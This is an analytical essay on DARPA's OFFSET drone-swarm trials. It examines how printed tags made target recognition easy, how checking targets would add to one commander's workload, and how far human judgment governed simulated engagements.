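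Adams was more cautious about the result. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University podcast interview, she described the work as a first step towards getting more data, not "a final solution". She hoped it would help persuade the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airspace, that one person could safely be responsible for many delivery drones. She also noted that the trials took place in military airspace.

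Her account of the commanders' experience was less complete, because it left out that one of the study's two participants had reported being overloaded. She said in the interview that workload had spiked for three to five minutes at a time, and that both commanders had answered no when she asked whether they had ever felt unable to continue. But when the researchers asked whether overload had ever kept them from sustaining their effort or performance, Commander 1 named two situations: choosing robots by hand when the dispatcher could not be trusted, and giving orders when position data were out of date. The two answers are compatible, since a person can feel overloaded and still carry on.

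## What the trials left out of the commander's task

When workload was measured at FX-6, the commander hardly ever had to judge whether a reported fighter really was one, because the robots read printed codes and looked up what they stood for. Someone supervising a swarm that may use force has to judge each target or rely on software to do it, and either would change the job.

### Recognition by lookup table

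DARPA (2020) described the codes at Camp Shelby as stand-ins for items of interest. They were also unusually hard to confuse with one another. Taranta and colleagues report that the tags at FX-6 came from the 48h12 family, in which each code has 48 black or white squares and any two codes differ in at least 12 of them. A camera would therefore have to misread six squares before a tag looked as much like another tag as like itself. Poor light or a bad angle would usually make a robot miss a tag, which is less dangerous than mistaking a medic for a gunman.

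The displays had little need to show uncertainty. In the planning program that Meyer and colleagues used, a panel listed each tag's number, what it represented, its position and the rover that had found it, but gave no confidence level for the identification. In RISE, a robot that had read only the outer part of a nested tag sent a correct but incomplete report, which it could complete by moving closer. A robot observing a real person could still mistake a length of pipe for a rifle, even after moving closer.

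Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* compares the CCAST commander's view to a virtual-reality strategy game. The comparison also fits how targets were identified, because a player doesn't have to wonder whether an enemy icon is an enemy. Brown and Adams describe a typical mission plan in which the swarm locates a "verified hostile" in the second phase and neutralizes it in the third. In the trials, a robot could verify a hostile by reading the right code.

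Adams and colleagues warn that a system that recognizes real objects may make more false identifications, or may have to show the commander a confidence level, and that either could add to the workload. They do not estimate how much, because it would depend on the error rate, the interface and the mission.

Even fairly good software can produce mostly false alarms when hostile people are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swarm sees 1,000 people, 20 of them hostile. The software flags 95% of the hostile people and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The commander then receives 19 correct alerts and about 29 false ones, so roughly three in five are wrong.

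Checking them would mostly take visual attention, the only component of workload that the researchers set to a fixed value in every shift. Their method would therefore have missed much of this extra work even if the trial had included it.

### Why the commander did not watch video

Live video is the obvious way to check a robot's report. I3 could show several feeds at once, in windows attached to the commander's controller or to the robots on the model town. Walker and colleagues show one feed from a fixed-wing aircraft in flight. In RISE, a user could open a robot's colour or depth video by drawing a symbol on its entry in a list.

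The CCAST team investigated live video feeds at earlier trials and found them of little use outdoors. According to Adams and colleagues, the images were poor, the network had little spare bandwidth, and robots were often out of contact. Robots had no link indoors, so they could not send live video from inside a room, where knowing who was there might have mattered most.

Northrop Grumman's mesh network could relay data out of buildings, but it lacked the capacity to carry the large volumes of simulated sensor data that RISE used for its virtual robots. So the team ran a separate wired network for them.

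Better radios would solve only part of the problem. Adams and colleagues think a commander could reasonably use a few camera feeds, but they expect even a few to increase the workload. The commander would have to open each feed, work out where the camera was pointing and then watch it, while the rest of the swarm kept operating.

CCAST's commander had no video but could see what kind of artifact a robot had reported and where, whether the swarm had dealt with it, and which robots were on their way to it. The commander could also send a second robot to look. At FX-6 that robot would have read the same code. In a real town it would have a new view of the scene, but if it ran the same recognition software, it might repeat the first robot's mistake.

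A still photograph sent with each alert would need much less bandwidth than video, and the commander could still view it if the robot lost contact. For checking targets, photographs therefore seem a better starting point than live feeds.

### Which engagements a person ordered

Neither team divided the work so that robots found targets and a person approved every one. The table shows what started each kind of response, according to the two teams' papers.

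| Response | What started it |
|---|---|
| Reporting a tag (RISE) | The robot, whatever task it was doing |
| Reading the inner code of a nested tag (RISE) | Mostly the robot's own software |
| Going to a medic or back to the launch zone after neutralization (CCAST) | The robot |
| Engaging a threat that the robot could not escape (RISE) | The robot, which interrupted its current movement |
| Securing or suppressing a hazard (CCAST) | The commander, who could choose the robots or leave that to the dispatcher |
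| Neutralizing a particular threat (RISE) | The operator, with a tactic called "secure artifact" |
| Starting the phase aimed at the main target (CCAST) | The commander, with a signal in the mission plan |

Taranta and colleagues use the inescapable threat as an example to explain their software, and they do not say how often it arose at FX-6. Adams and colleagues write that looking up a tag triggered any necessary responses from the robot, but they do not list those responses. The papers therefore show that a person could order an engagement and that the software allowed some responses without an order, but not how many of the neutralizations at FX-6 followed a human decision.

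Even when a person gave the order, software could decide important details. To use "secure artifact", RISE's operator drew a symbol on the map, and the program chose the artifact closest to it. This works well when artifacts are far apart, but if two people stood two metres apart and the reported position of each could be off by five metres, the icon closest to the symbol might belong to the wrong person.

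In CCAST, an order to move could amount to an order to engage, because a robot had to be close to a target to affect it by radio. Walker and colleagues add that some effects lasted only while the robot stayed nearby. If the robots had carried real weapons, placing a waypoint beside a target could have been a decision to use force.

I3's filtering would also matter more in that case. I3 showed civilians only in close-up views, so a commander who ordered a strike while looking at the whole town would not see an icon for a civilian standing beside the target.

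RISE required one kind of human confirmation. It could list intelligence messages by priority, and the commander had to acknowledge each one. Acknowledging a report, such as the location of a high-value target, confirmed that the commander had read it, but not that it was correct.

Mistakes also had little effect on the organizers' measures of success. *NIWC Pacific's swarming experimentation aims to advance autonomous warfare* (Piedfort, 2021) lists three of the Navy center's measures: ground covered, targets discovered and simulated threats neutralized, none of which would fall if a robot acted against a civilian.

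### Moving robots and judging targets

A commander can send sixty drones across a town with one order because the drones share a purpose and a wrong turn by one seldom matters, since the commander can recall it or send another. Decisions about whether to use force are much harder to make in bulk, because the commander can't undo a shot and what a robot detects in one doorway rarely helps in judging the next.

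A simple time budget shows the difference:

seconds of checking per minute = alerts per minute × seconds per check

In the first 20 minutes of RISE's run with 100 robots, the robots detected about 30 artifacts a minute. Most would not require a decision about force, but suppose one in ten did. That share and all the checking times in the table are invented.

| Alerts per minute | Seconds per check | Seconds of checking per minute |
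|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 6 | 15 | 90 |

With three alerts a minute and 15 seconds per check, the commander has 15 seconds of each minute left for all the work the job involved at FX-6. If alerts arrive at random and the commander does nothing but check them, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 22.5 seconds before each check begins, which is long enough for a hostile fighter to neutralize the robot.

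If false alarms double the number of alerts to six a minute and the commander can check only four, the backlog grows by two every minute. After ten minutes, 20 alerts are unchecked, and the commander will take five minutes to reach a new one.

CCAST averaged 147 tactics per shift, and no shift was shorter than an hour, so the commander gave fewer than two and a half orders a minute on average. Three checks a minute would have more than doubled the number of decisions the commander had to make.

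A larger swarm makes this harder. One person may be able to order a search by 200 robots as quickly as a search by 100, but 200 robots will probably find more, at least early in the search, and each possible target needs its own check.

The strongest reply is that a commander need not check every target. For example, they could authorize the swarm in advance to disable any explosive device in two particular streets during the next half hour, so that one decision would cover many devices. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons at the time of OFFSET, required systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a person to approve each target.

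In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross took a stricter position, calling on governments to rule out autonomous weapons that target people and to limit others by measures such as using them only where no civilians are present. A town like the one in OFFSET's scenario, whose artifacts included civilians, would not meet that condition.

Advance authorization seems workable for bombs, since a robot that disables a harmless box by radio does little damage. For people, it depends on the software distinguishing fighters from civilians, and at FX-6 a lookup table made that distinction. The trial therefore offers no evidence that a commander could safely authorize the swarm in advance to act against people.

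Reports from 2026 do not settle the matter either. Ukraine's cargo operators still fly the last minutes of each mission by hand, and the plan for the Pentagon's voice-control trial keeps OpenAI's technology out of targeting. Both arrangements keep the new automation away from the step where a mistake could do the most harm. But a cargo flight does not test target recognition, and the limits on OpenAI's role are still only a plan.

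### An enemy that stayed in place

FX-6 did have a simulated enemy, which disabled many robots. The organizers also changed artifacts between shifts, so a team could not simply reuse what it had learned the day before.

A code on a wall or a box stays where someone put it. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second could cross the whole town in less than four minutes, whereas RISE's map took 20 minutes to fade a place from current to fully out of date. That is reasonable for buildings, but a civilian's reported position could be wrong within seconds, and the commander would need a fresh sighting before allowing any force nearby.

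A real enemy would not provide even the approximate threat ranges that I3 drew as rings, so the commander would have to estimate them, perhaps from robot losses.

Neither team describes enemy jamming at FX-6. CCAST's own network failures give some idea of how jamming might affect the commander, since the longest overload of the trial came while the team was dealing with one of them. Deliberate jamming could be worse, because an enemy could time it for when the swarm most needed its commander.

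Jamming the whole 2.4 GHz band could have cut off some of RISE's aircraft from both ordinary commands and the emergency landing command. All of RISE's radios used that band, and although most types had a second channel at 5 GHz, one type fitted to aircraft did not. The emergency channel for landing every aircraft was also in the 2.4 GHz range. Jamming GPS would have affected the aircraft more than the ground robots, which had other ways to work out their position.

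RISE included some deception by the swarm, although the town had no human opponents to deceive. A robot could carry a simulated device for making false sounds, and a map could show where people would hear a fake firefight.

The teams also do not describe false codes meant to fool the robots. A real opponent could put out dummies to produce false alarms, or dress fighters as civilians so that the software missed them. If the commander had to check each alert, cheap dummies might be an effective weapon against the whole swarm, because each one would take up some of the commander's time.

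### The case for testing scale first

According to Adams and colleagues, OFFSET used tags so that the two teams could concentrate on increasing the number of robots. This was sensible because the teams already had trouble with radios, batteries and navigation, and unreliable recognition would have made it harder to work out why a run had failed. Northrop Grumman's team had at times used software that recognizes ordinary objects in camera images, so it could have added recognition later without redesigning the whole system.

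John Reeder, the Navy center's technical lead for OFFSET, similarly told Piedfort that the goal was to develop a framework for what a swarm could do once more capable robots existed. For that purpose, the tags were a reasonable substitute for a part that other engineers would supply.

The trials are a weaker basis for claims that the technology was nearly ready. In DARPA (2021), Timothy Chung said they had shown that these capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". His claim is most plausible for searching a town, where someone can correct a false report later, although even a scouting robot has to recognize what it sees.

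Some of those at FX-6 were considering uses beyond searching. John Watson, who ran training at Fort Campbell, told Steinquest that a swarm could scout a town and "validate threats" in place of soldiers. Brian Black, from an Army weapons development center, was interested in ways to make the technology lethal. A lethal swarm would depend on validating threats, a task the tags had made easy in the trials.

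The organizers could have tested part of this without better cameras. Both systems used software to turn a tag's number into a meaning. The organizers could have changed that step so that one tag in twenty gave the wrong meaning, or a robot reported a hostile fighter with only 70% confidence. The commander would then have had to confirm each target before a robot engaged it.

The researchers could have run the same mission with and without these errors to measure how much the checks added to the commander's workload and how many wrong targets the commander approved. They could have done this with simulated robots in the hotel conference room on the day it rained.
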